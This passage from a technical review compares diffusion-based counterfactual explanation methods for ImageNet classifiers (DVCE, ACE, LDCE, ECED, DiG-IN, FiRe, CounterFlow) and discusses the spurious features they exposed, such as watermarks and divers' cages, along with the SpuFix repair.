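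DVCE then scales this to length 1, which gives (0.87, 0.5) again. A helper gradient 40° or 100° away from v would give the same result. When the helper's gradient lies outside the cone, a step always consists of 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it, in the helper's direction, however strongly the two classifiers disagree.

This is the usual case. When Farid and colleagues measured the angles while making counterfactuals of 100 images, about 97.7% exceeded 60°. They point out that directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in 196,608 dimensions is typically about 0.002. The helper therefore contributes a fixed amount at nearly every step, which supports their objection that the helper confounds the explanation.

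The geometry also shows why the projection is an attractive compromise. A step along u raises the explained classifier's log-probability 87% as fast as a step of the same length along v. In exchange for the 13% loss, the image also moves half a step in a direction set by the robust classifier. That half step probably affects the image's appearance more than its size suggests. A robust classifier's gradient lies closer to the data manifold, so the diffusion model is more likely to keep the changes it adds and to remove the noise from the ordinary classifier's gradient.

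### How wide should the cone be?

Augustin and colleagues varied the angle from 1° to 50° while explaining a ConvNeXt classifier. The table lists their observations alongside the two parts of a step outside the cone, which are calculated from the formula for u.

| Cone angle | Part along the explained classifier's gradient | Part from the helper | Features of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.00 | 0.02 | often missing |
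| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 | often missing |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | visible in all examples |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.77 | visible in all examples |

They chose 30° because it was wide enough for features to appear but stayed fairly close to the gradient of the classifier they wanted to explain. Beyond 45°, the helper would contribute more to the step than that classifier. The choice is sensible, but it rests on a few images judged by eye. The experiment also shows that the helper must contribute substantially for recognisable features to appear, although swapping one robust helper for another changed the images about as little as changing the random seed.

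### An error in the printed formula

Augustin and colleagues claim that a small enough step along the projected gradient always raises the explained classifier's log-probability for the target class, but not necessarily the helper's. A calculation with their printed formula gives the opposite result.

The component of the projected gradient along v is ⟨u, w⟩ · cos 30°, so it has the same sign as ⟨u, w⟩, which is the cosine of the angle between u and w. That angle is 30° smaller than the angle between v and w. If v and w are more than 120° apart, the cosine is negative and the projected gradient points downhill for the explained classifier.

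For example, suppose the helper gradient u is (−0.87, 0.5), which is 150° from v. Then ⟨u, w⟩ = −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, and the formula gives −0.5 × (0.87, 0.5), or (−0.43, −0.25). Scaled to length 1, the step is (−0.87, −0.5), which lowers the explained classifier's log-probability at 87% of the fastest possible rate. The step still raises the helper's log-probability, because the inner product of u and the projected gradient is positive. When u is outside the cone, this inner product equals ⟨u, w⟩², so it is never negative.

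In this case, the nearest point in the cone is its tip, which means taking no step. An implementation could set the projected gradient to zero beyond 120°, or always step along u, which does point uphill. The error probably matters little in practice, because nearly perpendicular gradients stay well below 120° and only strongly opposed ones would trigger it.

### Measuring realism with the cross-over test

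A method can get a good FID score by returning the original photograph, as Boreiko and colleagues had warned. Augustin and colleagues therefore designed a cross-over test. They divided groups of similar ImageNet classes into two sets, with 5,504 and 4,576 test images, and assigned each image a similar target class from the other set. They then computed the FID between the counterfactuals aimed at each set's classes and real training images of those classes, and averaged the two scores.

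If cheetahs are in A and leopards in B, a cheetah that a method returns unchanged is now compared with B images such as leopards. The unaltered photographs scored 41.5, so a method has to score lower than that to show that it adds features of the target classes, and all three methods did. The l1.5 method in the table is the direct search by Boreiko and colleagues. Lower values are better in every row except confidence.

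| Measure | DVCE | l1.5 search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-over FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| mean confidence in target class | 93.2% | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| l1 distance | 12,799 | 5,139 | 35,678 |
| l1.5 distance | 293 | 139 | 722 |
| l2 distance | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| LPIPS distance | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

DVCE clearly had the best FID, and its confidence was nearly the same as the direct search's. But its images were much further from the originals, with each colour value changing by about 17 out of 255 on average. Some of this change may be fine texture that the diffusion model redrew without altering what the image shows, though the perceptual LPIPS distance was also larger than for the direct search.

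The direct search may have been at a disadvantage because its budget of 150 was three times the one Boreiko and colleagues usually used, and large budgets tend to produce artefacts. Augustin and colleagues chose this budget because it gave the highest confidence and still changed the images less than the other methods did. A smaller budget might have produced more natural images at lower confidence.

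A more serious limitation is that all three methods explained the same robust ResNet-50, because the direct search works only on robust classifiers. DVCE therefore ran without a helper or a cone projection. The test shows that adding a diffusion model makes a robust classifier's counterfactuals more realistic, but it provides no evidence about ordinary classifiers.

As examples, Augustin and colleagues changed eight photographs into two target classes each for three ordinary classifiers, Swin, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, without adjusting any settings. Confidence in the target class was at least 89% for 47 of the 48 resulting images. When a mosque was changed into a church or a stupa, the changes were mainly in the roofs and towers for all three classifiers. Other examples pointed to spurious features, such as flowers for the class "bee".

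Farid and colleagues later tested DVCE on an ordinary ResNet-50 and compared it with the direct search on a robust one. The classifiers assigned nearly equal shares of images to the target class, 84.0% for DVCE and 83.8% for the direct search. DVCE no longer had an advantage in FID, with 23.9 compared with 22.4 for the direct search. A variant of FID that doesn't reward leaving images unchanged gave 29.0 and 28.4. These scores compare counterfactuals with original photographs instead of images of the target classes, so they don't contradict the cross-over result. But they suggest that DVCE's clear lead in realism in that result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

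### What 20 people thought

Augustin and colleagues also asked 20 researchers in machine learning and related fields, none of whom worked on counterfactual images, to judge 44 counterfactuals, again for the robust ResNet-50. For each one, the participants saw the original and the three methods' versions in random order. They answered the same three questions as in the earlier study by Boreiko and colleagues.

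| Judgement | DVCE | l1.5 search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| meaningful features | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| subtle, yet understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

DVCE scored highest for meaningful features, but Blended Diffusion scored much higher than the other methods for realism, despite having the worst FID. Augustin and colleagues explain that participants could call an image realistic whether or not it showed the target class. When asked to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, Blended Diffusion left the photograph essentially unchanged. The result looked realistic to 80% of the participants, but only 20% saw meaningful features in it. Its attempt to turn a jellyfish into brain coral also looked natural but showed no coral.

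This explanation is plausible and fits the cross-over test, where a natural image of the wrong class scores badly, but it probably isn't complete. On average, Blended Diffusion changed images more than the other methods, so unchanged photographs can't account for most of its results. A fairer comparison would count only images that participants found both meaningful and realistic. The paper also describes the choice of Blended Diffusion's images in two incompatible ways, as using a single setting for all images and as taking the most confident of six results. Whatever the reason for Blended Diffusion's lead, participants found only about a third of DVCE's counterfactuals realistic.

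### Failures and running cost

Augustin and colleagues report two common kinds of failure. Some images are blurry, which they attribute to the diffusion model because its ordinary samples and the images from Blended Diffusion are blurry too. In other cases the target class is too unlike the original. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* measured the second problem by also using unsuitable targets, such as kinds of food for photographs of animals. With these targets, the share of counterfactuals that the explained classifier assigned to the target class fell from 95% to 72% for ConvNeXt and from 90% to 55% for Swin. Other classifiers recognised the target class in 12% to 23% of ConvNeXt's counterfactuals for these targets, compared with 28% to 54% for similar classes.

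In the same evaluation, the helper made results worse for one classifier, SimCLR, a network that learns its features from unlabelled images. SimCLR assigned 57% of its counterfactuals to the target class without the helper but only 45% with it. The researchers suspect this is because its gradients differ strongly from the helper's. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the other ordinary classifiers did better with the helper even though near-perpendicular gradients seem to be normal.

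DVCE is also slow. On a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, Augustin and colleagues needed five minutes to generate six images with the cone projection and three minutes without it. Farid and colleagues reported a similar time per image, with four images taking 210 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer card. Newer hardware and larger batches make it much faster. The 2023 evaluation produced 92,400 images in about two days on four A100 processors, or less than eight seconds of processor time per image, though half of those images did not use the projection.

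Obtaining a robust classifier is often a bigger obstacle than DVCE's running time. DVCE needs both a robust classifier and a diffusion model for the same kind of images as the classifier being explained, and someone who wants to explain a classifier may not have the data to train them. Augustin and colleagues suggested replacing the cone projection with another way of removing noise from an ordinary classifier's gradient.

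## Can the robust classifier be left out?

Several methods published since 2023 explain ordinary classifiers without DVCE's robust helper classifier. They all rely more heavily on the image generator, but use it at different points in the process. Where they use it affects what needs training and how much the explained classifier contributes to the result.

### Attacking through a diffusion filter

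Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put a diffusion model in front of the ordinary classifier. Their method, ACE, adds a moderate amount of noise to the current image x′ and has the diffusion model remove it again. The result is a filtered copy F(x′), and the search minimises

loss(F(x′), target class) + λ · d(x′, x).

A faint adversarial pattern disappears in the added noise, and the diffusion model doesn't restore it, so it doesn't affect the loss. Only changes that the diffusion model reconstructs, such as a raised corner of the mouth, can help the attack. The attack is projected gradient descent with 50 steps and no limit on the size of the perturbation. Each step passes the gradient back through the whole denoising process, so ACE uses a coarse schedule with few denoising steps. For one set of faces, it adds noise up to level 5 out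 of 50.

The filter also alters parts of the image that are irrelevant to the decision, such as the hair when the target is a smile. ACE therefore marks the areas that differ most from the original and has the diffusion model repaint only those. At every denoising step, it replaces the rest of the image with a noisy copy of the original, so the finished image matches the original outside the marked areas.

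In a sense, ACE builds a robust classifier by combining its filter with the ordinary classifier. The combination ignores much of the noise that the classifier alone responds to, and the search follows the gradient of the two together. The ordinary classifier's weights don't change, so it loses no accuracy.

The diffusion model probably doesn't filter out every adversarial change. In one test on smiles, Jeanneret and colleagues passed the images through the model once more, without restricting the changes to the marked areas. The classifier then put 99.97% of the images in the target class with the coarse schedule, but only 93.4% with the full schedule. The researchers expected a drop because the search had used the coarse schedule. But a clearly visible smile should survive either schedule, so a few per cent of the decisions may have depended on details of the particular filter used in the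 search.

Most of the evidence for ACE comes from two-way decisions about faces and driving scenes. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, its smile counterfactuals had an FID of 1.27, compared with 3.17 for DiME, an earlier diffusion method (lower is better). Leaving pixels unchanged improves FID, so the researchers also computed a "split FID", which compares the counterfactuals of one half of the images with the originals of the other half. ACE's lead was smaller on this measure, 3.97 against 4.89. For driving scenes, where the classifier chooses between "forward" and "slow down", the split FID was 6.25 for ACE and 11.40 for DiME.

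ACE had much less success on ImageNet, where it was tested on only three pairs of classes. When it penalised the l1 distance, just 47% of its images for the pair zebra and sorrel (a chestnut horse) were classified as the target class.

### Using the generator to filter the gradient

Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations (LDCE), by Farid and colleagues, filters the gradient rather than the image. It uses a latent diffusion model, in which an autoencoder first compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. The diffusion model adds and removes noise in the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Compression alone doesn't prevent adversarial changes. When Farid and colleagues followed the classifier's gradient in the latent without a diffusion model, the changes were imperceptible.

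The generator can denoise an image with or without a class label or text prompt, so it provides estimates of both ∇ log p(x | c) and ∇ log p(x). Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of ∇ log p(c | x). The explained classifier's gradient should estimate the same quantity, so LDCE compares the two estimates at each position of the latent. It keeps the classifier's gradient where the angle between them is below a threshold and sets it to zero elsewhere.

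Suppose each position holds two numbers and the generator's estimate at one position is (2, 1). If the classifier gradient there is (3, 1), it is 8° away from the estimate, and LDCE keeps it unchanged. If the gradient is (1, −2), it is 90° away, and LDCE replaces it with (0, 0).

DVCE's cone projection mixes the helper's gradient into the step, but LDCE never adds the generator's estimate of the class. LDCE also runs the denoising without the label or prompt, so the generator's estimate can only remove parts of the classifier's gradient. This still affects the step considerably, because LDCE rescales what remains to a fixed length. If only one position in ten remains, the full length is concentrated in those positions.

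Some noise will also get through. Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image generator that LDCE can use, has only four numbers at each position, so with a threshold of 45°, for example, about 9% of unrelated gradients would pass by chance.

Farid and colleagues tested LDCE on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Method | Reached target class | FID | Split FID | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
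| DVCE | 84.0% | 23.9 | 29.0 | 6,453 |
| LDCE without the filter | 98.4% | 21.7 | 27.1 | 12,337 |
| LDCE, filter based on class labels | 83.1% | 14.0 | 19.3 | 12,375 |
| LDCE, filter based on text | 84.4% | 21.0 | 26.5 | 11,577 |

The filter lowers the share of images that reach the target class by about 14 percentage points, as expected if it removes adversarial changes. The text version is hardly more realistic than LDCE without the filter. The class-label version is much more realistic, but its generator was trained on ImageNet. The text version's practical advantage is that none of its parts need training on the explained classifier's data.

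LDCE's images are almost twice as far from the originals as DVCE's. Farid and colleagues attribute this to fine details that the decoder fills in. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the numbers how much of the distance those details account for. LDCE's text version took 39 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, compared with about 52 for DVCE and 184 for ACE.

### Restricting the change to one region

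ECED, the method in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025), selects the region to edit before changing the image. It computes a class activation map, a coarse saliency map from one of the network's late layers, for the class of the original image. The region consists of the positions where this map exceeds 0.5. Stable Diffusion repaints the region with the target class as its text prompt, and repeated attacks on the latent then raise the classifier's confidence. At each step, ECED sets the gradient to zero outside the region.

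The pruned gradient is less than 90° from the full one as long as any nonzero entry remains, because their inner product is the sum of the squares of the remaining entries, which is positive. For example, if the full gradient is (3, 1) and pruning leaves (3, 0), the inner product is 3 × 3 = 9. A small enough step along the pruned gradient therefore still improves the objective, but this doesn't guarantee that the search reaches the target class. In a test on 100 images, all did so with a threshold of 0.5, but only 95% did at 0.7, which leaves a smaller region to edit.

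ECED changes only the region that contains the evidence for the original class. This keeps the background intact but can hide what the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises bees partly by the flowers around them, ECED can't show this by adding flowers outside that region.

Luu and colleagues used the same three pairs of ImageNet classes as ACE, as did Farid and colleagues in a smaller test. The table shows results for ResNet-50. Similarity is measured between the original and the counterfactual in another network's feature space, with a maximum of 1.

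| Class pair | Method | Reached target class | Split FID | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra and sorrel | ACE, l2 | 81.0% | 98.4 | 0.90 |
| | LDCE, class labels | 88.0% | 107.2 | 0.78 |
| | LDCE, text | 81.0% | 107.2 | 0.71 |
| | ECED | 98.5% | 97.8 | 0.86 |
| cheetah and cougar | ACE, l2 | 95.0% | 102.5 | 0.88 |
| | LDCE, class labels | 100.0% | 91.8 | 0.62 |
| | LDCE, text | 98.0% | 117.0 | 0.59 |
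| | ECED | 100.0% | 76.6 | 0.96 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | ACE, l2 | 97.0% | 160.4 | 0.78 |
| | LDCE, class labels | 99.0% | 140.7 | 0.63 |
| | LDCE, text | 99.0% | 162.4 | 0.61 |
| | ECED | 100.0% | 71.2 | 0.94 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that LDCE outperforms ACE on nearly every measure. Of the three measures here, LDCE does so only on the share of images that reach the target class, and even there its text version ties with ACE on zebras and sorrels. ACE's images are more similar to the originals for all three pairs, and neither method is consistently better on split FID.

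ECED has the best split FID for every pair, but the comparison is rough because ECED used images of 512 by 512 pixels and LDCE used 256 by 256, and because the split FID depends on how one divides the images. Luu and colleagues also report a large advantage over DVCE, but in that test DVCE explained a Swin transformer and ECED a ResNet-50 or VGG-16. On the CelebA-HQ portraits, ECED's smile images had a worse FID than ACE's (7.56 against 3.21), even though they had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for faces.

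ECED takes about 150 seconds per image, which Luu and colleagues compare with 184 seconds for ACE and 52 for DVCE. The ACE and DVCE figures match Farid and colleagues' timings on a consumer graphics card, but ECED ran on an A100, a much faster data-centre processor. On the same hardware, ECED would probably be the slowest of the three.

### Searching through the inputs of Stable Diffusion

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the inputs from which Stable Diffusion generates the image, rather than the image itself. With a deterministic sampler, the image is a differentiable function of the starting noise and text, so backpropagation can compute how the classifier's output depends on those inputs. Storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, so DiG-IN recomputes them as needed.

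To make a counterfactual, DiG-IN goes through four steps:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in a sentence that contains the original class name, such as "an image of a dog at the beach".
2. An inversion procedure finds starting noise and text inputs with which Stable Diffusion closely reproduces the photograph.
3. DiG-IN replaces the original class name with the target's, which gives "an image of a cat at the beach". To preserve the layout, it reuses the attention maps from the reproduction, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the image.
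4. Starting from these inputs, it takes 20 optimisation steps on the starting noise and on the numbers that encode the text.

The last step maximises

log p(target class | x′) − w · ‖(1 − S) ⊙ (x′ − x)‖²,

plus a similar penalty in the latent. S is a mask with values near 1 on the object and near 0 in the background, which DiG-IN obtains from the attention maps and a segmentation model. The penalty therefore applies only to the background, and the object can change its colour and shape freely. DVCE penalises every pixel, which makes a change such as turning one kind of vehicle into another much harder.

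The search thus starts from an edited picture rather than the photograph. Stable Diffusion has normally added features of the target class to this picture before the explained classifier has any influence. The optimisation still matters. In one example, where a Walker hound was to be changed into a redbone (another breed of hound), optimisation raised the classifier's confidence in the new class from 0.00 for the edited picture to 0.99. Different classifiers can also lead to visibly different images from the same starting point.

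DiG-IN also counters adversarial noise by taking several random crops of the generated image at each step, adding a little noise to each and averaging the loss over them. Like SmoothGrad, this suppresses the parts of the gradient that vary between crops. For a photograph of a house finch with "goldfinch" as the target, the plain gradient was noisy and spread over the whole image, while the averaged one was concentrated on the bird. Adding too much noise made the gradient too coarse to use.

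Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with DVCE in a user study. They drew 30 ImageNet examples at random from more than 3,000, and 30 volunteers each judged between 1 and 30 of them. The explained classifier was a vision transformer with ordinary training, so DVCE needed the help of a robust classifier.

| Judgement | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
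| changes mainly the class object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| better overall | 18.1% | 59.5% |

In the remaining 22.5% of comparisons, the volunteers rated the two images as equally good. The difference between the methods is large, and it concerns the kind of classifier that people use in practice. But the researchers excluded examples in which either method reached less than 80% confidence, so the study doesn't measure how often each method fails. The volunteers also judged only the images, and a picture that starts from a text prompt will often look good whether or not it shows what the classifier responds to.

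The paper also shows examples outside ImageNet, for birds, cars, food and faces, all with the same settings. The failures mostly come from Stable Diffusion and the prompt edit. Stable Diffusion doesn't associate "Clumber" with a breed of spaniel, so it generated a person instead of a dog, and the optimisation could not correct this. In other cases the new prompt changed the layout so much that 20 steps were not enough to restore it.

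### Generators built for the task

The 2026 methods again use generators trained for each dataset, and are much faster. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual sequence of falling noise levels with a single level. It starts from a mix of 60% photograph and 40% noise and improves this noisy image in up to 15 rounds. In each round, a generator predicts a clean image in a single step, the classifier's gradient on that image shows how to change the noisy one, and a saliency map limits the change to a small area. FiRe stops when the classifier's confidence in the target class reaches 85%.

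On smaller CelebA portraits of 128 by 128 pixels, FiRe made 1,000 smile counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about 0.4 seconds each. It was roughly three times as fast as MaskDiME, a diffusion method from earlier in 2026. The time doesn't include training the generator, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours per dataset on four data-centre processors.

The researchers built the method up piece by piece on the CelebA-HQ smile task:

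| Version | Reached target class | Split FID |
|---|---|---|
| one round | 41.6% | 38.5 |
| 15 rounds, falling noise levels | 90.3% | 42.2 |
| 15 rounds, fixed noise level | 95.2% | 30.2 |
| the same with FiRe's masks | 99.9% | 24.3 |
| with guidance that adapts to the confidence | 99.9% | 22.9 |
| with early stopping | 99.9% | 17.9 |

The fixed noise level clearly helps, but masks and early stopping together account for about as much of the improvement. Both work by changing less of the image. This is desirable in a counterfactual, though it means the final score is only partly due to a better way of generating images.

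FiRe had a better FID than MaskDiME on all four face tasks, which concern smiles and age, and on a task that removes pacemakers from chest X-rays (17.4 against 22.0), but Zeng and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet. Success rates are hard to compare between papers. For ACE's l2 version on the age task, Zeng and colleagues reported 77.5% and Jeanneret and colleagues reported 99.35%, although both reported an FID of 2.08.

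*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier when training the generator rather than during the search. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity at which an image should change. During training, the method picks a source class and a target class, takes a batch of images that the explained classifier assigns to each, and pairs every source image x₀ with the most similar target image x₁ in the batch. At a random time t between 0 and 1, the network receives the blend (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁ and the two classes, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. If a pixel is 0.2 in the source image and 0.8 in the target image, the correct velocity is 0.6 at every time t.

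A second loss depends on whether the explained classifier assigns the target class to the result of following the predicted velocity for a short distance. This loss has more weight as t approaches 1. To explain a new image, CounterFlow follows the learned velocities from that image without computing any classifier gradient. It therefore avoids an adversarial attack at that stage, but it requires training a new generator for every classifier.

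Two accurate classifiers would also divide the training images in almost the same way, so only the second loss could make their explanations differ much. Sevellec and colleagues report that CounterFlow matches or improves on earlier methods with a fraction of the computation. Their examples are handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which are much easier than ImageNet.

### What each route gives up

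Searching with a robust classifier alone requires no generator, but the model being explained is then less accurate. DVCE avoids this loss of accuracy, but it depends on a separate robust classifier to guide the search.

ACE and FiRe need neither a helper nor class names. However, they need a generator for the same kind of images as the classifier, and someone may have to train that generator. There is also little or no evidence that they work well on ImageNet. They seem best suited to specialised images with plenty of available data, such as X-rays. A general text-to-image generator may perform poorly on these, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge for biomedical data.

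For everyday photographs, LDCE, ECED and DiG-IN can use Stable Diffusion without modification, but they then depend on what it associates with the name of the target class. LDCE depends on this least, because it uses the name only to determine which parts of the classifier's gradient to keep. In ECED and DiG-IN, the name also guides image generation. DiG-IN has the best evidence that it produces convincing images for many classes, but LDCE is the safer choice for finding out what an ordinary classifier responds to.

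## Have these explanations exposed real faults in classifiers?

Counterfactuals have exposed real faults in ImageNet classifiers, but researchers have properly tested only some of the reported faults. If a watermark appears in a counterfactual for an apple, it may not be what changed the classifier's answer, because the search alters thousands of pixel values at once. Finding watermarks in the training images makes it more plausible that the classifier relies on them. A stronger test is to add only the watermark to other photographs and see whether the classifier's answers change.

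### A watermark on apples

Boreiko and colleagues ran this test for the class "granny smith", a green apple. They made counterfactuals by direct search on a robust ResNet-50, and the results kept containing marks that looked like text. The training photographs contained almost no text apart from watermarks, so the researchers suspected these were the source and checked the images by hand. Of 1,300 training images, 90 had a watermark, and 53 of those came from the picture agency iStockphoto. Other classes also contain watermarked images, but such a large share from one agency seems to be specific to this class.

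They then put a copy of the iStockphoto watermark on the test images. In one example, the robust classifier correctly classified a photograph of a bell pepper with 95% confidence, but with the watermark added, it classified the same photograph as a granny smith with 65% confidence. The table shows results for three classifiers with and without the watermark. Precision is the share of images the classifier labels "granny smith" that show one, and recall is the share of granny smith images it labels correctly.

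| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, granny smith | Recall, granny smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The counterfactuals explained only the robust classifier, but the two ordinary ones had the same fault, and precision fell most for the ordinary ResNet-50. The other, an EfficientNet, was also trained on JFT-300M, a private collection of 300 million images. Boreiko and colleagues take the EfficientNet's result as a sign that JFT-300M contains similar watermarks, but the network was also trained on ImageNet's own labels, which could explain the result by themselves.

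The drops in precision make the fault look larger than it is. All the recall figures fit a test set with 30 granny smiths, so the counts can be worked out. The ordinary ResNet-50 wrongly labelled 3 images "granny smith" without the watermark and 22 with it. These errors rose from 14 to 27 for the robust classifier and from 3 to 13 for the EfficientNet. At 30 images per class, the test set would have about 30,000 photographs, so the watermark alone rarely makes a classifier label an image "granny smith".

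The watermark also lowered accuracy across all classes, because its lines resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel". For the ordinary ResNet-50, the 13.7-point drop means about 4,100 more mistakes. If these were spread evenly over a thousand classes, each would get about 4, compared with 19 for "granny smith". The association between the watermark and "granny smith" is therefore probably real, and repeating the test with another agency's watermark would show how specific it is.

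### Cages, hands, flowers and tigers

Boreiko and colleagues found a second fault in the class "white shark". Changing a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" added a shark coming in from the left, while changing it towards "white shark" added only a grid. Grids often appeared for white sharks but not for tiger sharks or hammerheads. Many of the training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the diver taking the picture. The researchers could find this fault without a photograph of a white shark, whereas a saliency map can only highlight what is in the image.

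Human fingers and even faces appeared in counterfactuals for "tench", a freshwater fish. Anglers like to pose with this fish, so many of its training images show people holding one. The choice of distance affected whether these faults were visible. The l1.5 and l2 searches both revealed the watermark, the cage and the hands, but the l1 search produced mostly artefacts.

Augustin and colleagues found two more cases with DVCE, their diffusion method. Counterfactuals for "bee" gained flowers instead of a bee. In the training photographs of bees, the flower is often much larger than the insect. Counterfactuals for "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, gained a tiger's face. The training images for this class include actual tigers, even though "tiger" is a separate class, so the fault is more a labelling error than a spurious feature.

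| Target class | What appeared | Probable source | Check beyond the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| granny smith | text | iStockphoto watermarks | watermark added to test images |
| white shark | grid | divers' cages | training images inspected |
| tench | fingers, faces | anglers | training images inspected |
| bee | flowers | flowers larger than the bee | training images inspected |
| tiger cat | tiger faces | mislabelled tigers | training images inspected |

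For the last four classes, neither paper reports a test that adds only the suspected feature to other photographs. The mislabelled tigers are a fault in the dataset whatever such a test would find. The other three explanations are plausible, but looking at the images doesn't show how much a cage, a hand or a flower contributes to the classifier's decisions.

### The watermark missing from Swin and ConvNeXt

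When Augustin and colleagues repeated the "granny smith" search with DVCE, text appeared for the robust ResNet-50 but not for two ordinary classifiers, Swin and ConvNeXt. They tentatively suggest that training on ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 classes, weakened the association before these two networks were fine-tuned on the usual thousand, but they say only a more detailed analysis could confirm this. The EfficientNet result counts somewhat against the idea, because that network was also trained on a very large additional dataset and its precision still fell by 22 points.

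Swin and ConvNeXt may also respond to the watermark even if DVCE does not draw it. A counterfactual shows one set of changes that is enough to reach the target class. If a rounder shape and green skin are enough, DVCE can reach the class without adding text, so the absence of text is weak evidence of how the classifier would treat a watermarked photograph.

Adding the iStockphoto watermark to the test images and measuring the two networks' precision for "granny smith" would settle this. If their precision drops as it did for the ordinary ResNet-50, DVCE missed a real fault. If it holds steady, comparing the same network trained with and without ImageNet-22k would show whether the larger dataset is the reason.

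The features that did appear are also hard to interpret. Human features appeared in the "tench" counterfactuals for both networks, and the cage appeared for Swin. But DVCE's helper was the same robust ResNet-50 in which Boreiko and colleagues had found these faults, so the helper may have introduced them. The flowers and tiger faces may also have come from the helper, since they appeared when DVCE explained the robust ResNet-50 by itself. Without a separate test, these images are weak evidence about the ordinary classifiers.

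### A search through all of ImageNet

These five cases came from looking at counterfactuals for a few classes. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) screened all thousand ImageNet classes. They call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the class even when no object of that class is in the image. For example, about 15% of the training images for "hummingbird" show a bird feeder and another 15% show part of one, and classifiers trained on them label a feeder without a bird as a hummingbird. Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal this fault, because test photographs that show a feeder usually show a hummingbird too.

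A second kind of harmful feature belongs to two classes but is more common in one of them. Fireboats and fountains both spray jets of water. If more training images with jets show fireboats than fountains, a classifier may mistake a fountain for a fireboat.

To avoid inspecting counterfactuals one by one, the researchers split each class score into parts. The last layer of their robust ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, and each neuron's activation, multiplied by its weight, adds something to the score for a class. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these contributions vary most across the training images of the class. If d lists how far an image's contributions are from the class average, and v_l is the direction of component l, the score is

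f(x) = constant + Σ_l α_l(x), with α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) · ⟨d, v_l⟩.

Suppose there are only two neurons and d is (3, 1), so the score is 4 above the average. If the directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the first component contributes 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and the second 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, which again add up to 4. In the real network, one of the components for "hummingbird" corresponds to the feeder.

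To see what a component represents, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximize that component, staying within an l2 distance of 30. This search is nearly the same as the one used for counterfactuals, and it needs a robust classifier for the same reason. For the feeder component, it produced a picture of a feeder with no bird. If the classifier is also confident that such a picture shows a hummingbird, the feature is probably harmful.

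The researchers made these pictures for the 128 components that varied most in each class and kept the ten pictures that the classifier assigned to the class most confidently. A machine learning researcher then compared each picture with the five training images that activated the component most, using heat maps to see which areas mattered. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 suspected spurious features. A second person rejected 15 of them, which left 322 features in 233 classes.

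Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that showed only the spurious feature. In their examples, four ImageNet classifiers assigned such photographs to the associated class, and even labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird". This is strong evidence because it involved no image generator and the fault also appeared in classifiers other than the robust model. But the researchers used the components to find the photographs, which favours images likely to trigger the mistake. The results therefore prove that the mistake happens, but they don't show that a typical feeder causes it.

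The total of 322 is also only a rough guide because it depends on human judgement. The second person could remove features from the list but not add any that the first had missed. The review covered only ten components per class, all from a single robust network.

### Repairing a classifier without retraining it

The same way of splitting the score allows a simple repair, which Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix. It removes whatever the spurious components add to the score:

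repaired score = f(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the spurious components.

For example, a "hummingbird" score might include a constant of 1. In a photograph of a feeder without a bird, the feeder might add 4 and the missing bird might subtract 2, for a total of 3. SpuFix removes the 4, which lowers the score to −1. It does not change negative contributions because they can represent a different feature.

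SpuFix needs no new labels and no retraining. To apply it to another classifier, the researchers look for a direction in that classifier's last layer whose values rise and fall with the robust model's spurious component across the training images. They report that the repair consistently reduced dependence on the harmful features, even in recent classifiers with quite different architectures, and had a negligible effect on test accuracy.

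The small effect on accuracy is reassuring, because the repair also lowers the score of a real hummingbird at a feeder. If the bird adds 3, the total falls from 8 to 4, and another class could then score higher. The repair also works only for features that someone has already identified.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN, the method that searches through the inputs of Stable Diffusion, can look for faults without starting from a photograph. Its developers generate an image from the prompt "a photograph of a", followed by a class name, and adjust it to maximise

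p_f(class | x) − p_g(class | x),

where f and g are two classifiers. The search therefore looks for images that only f assigns to the class.

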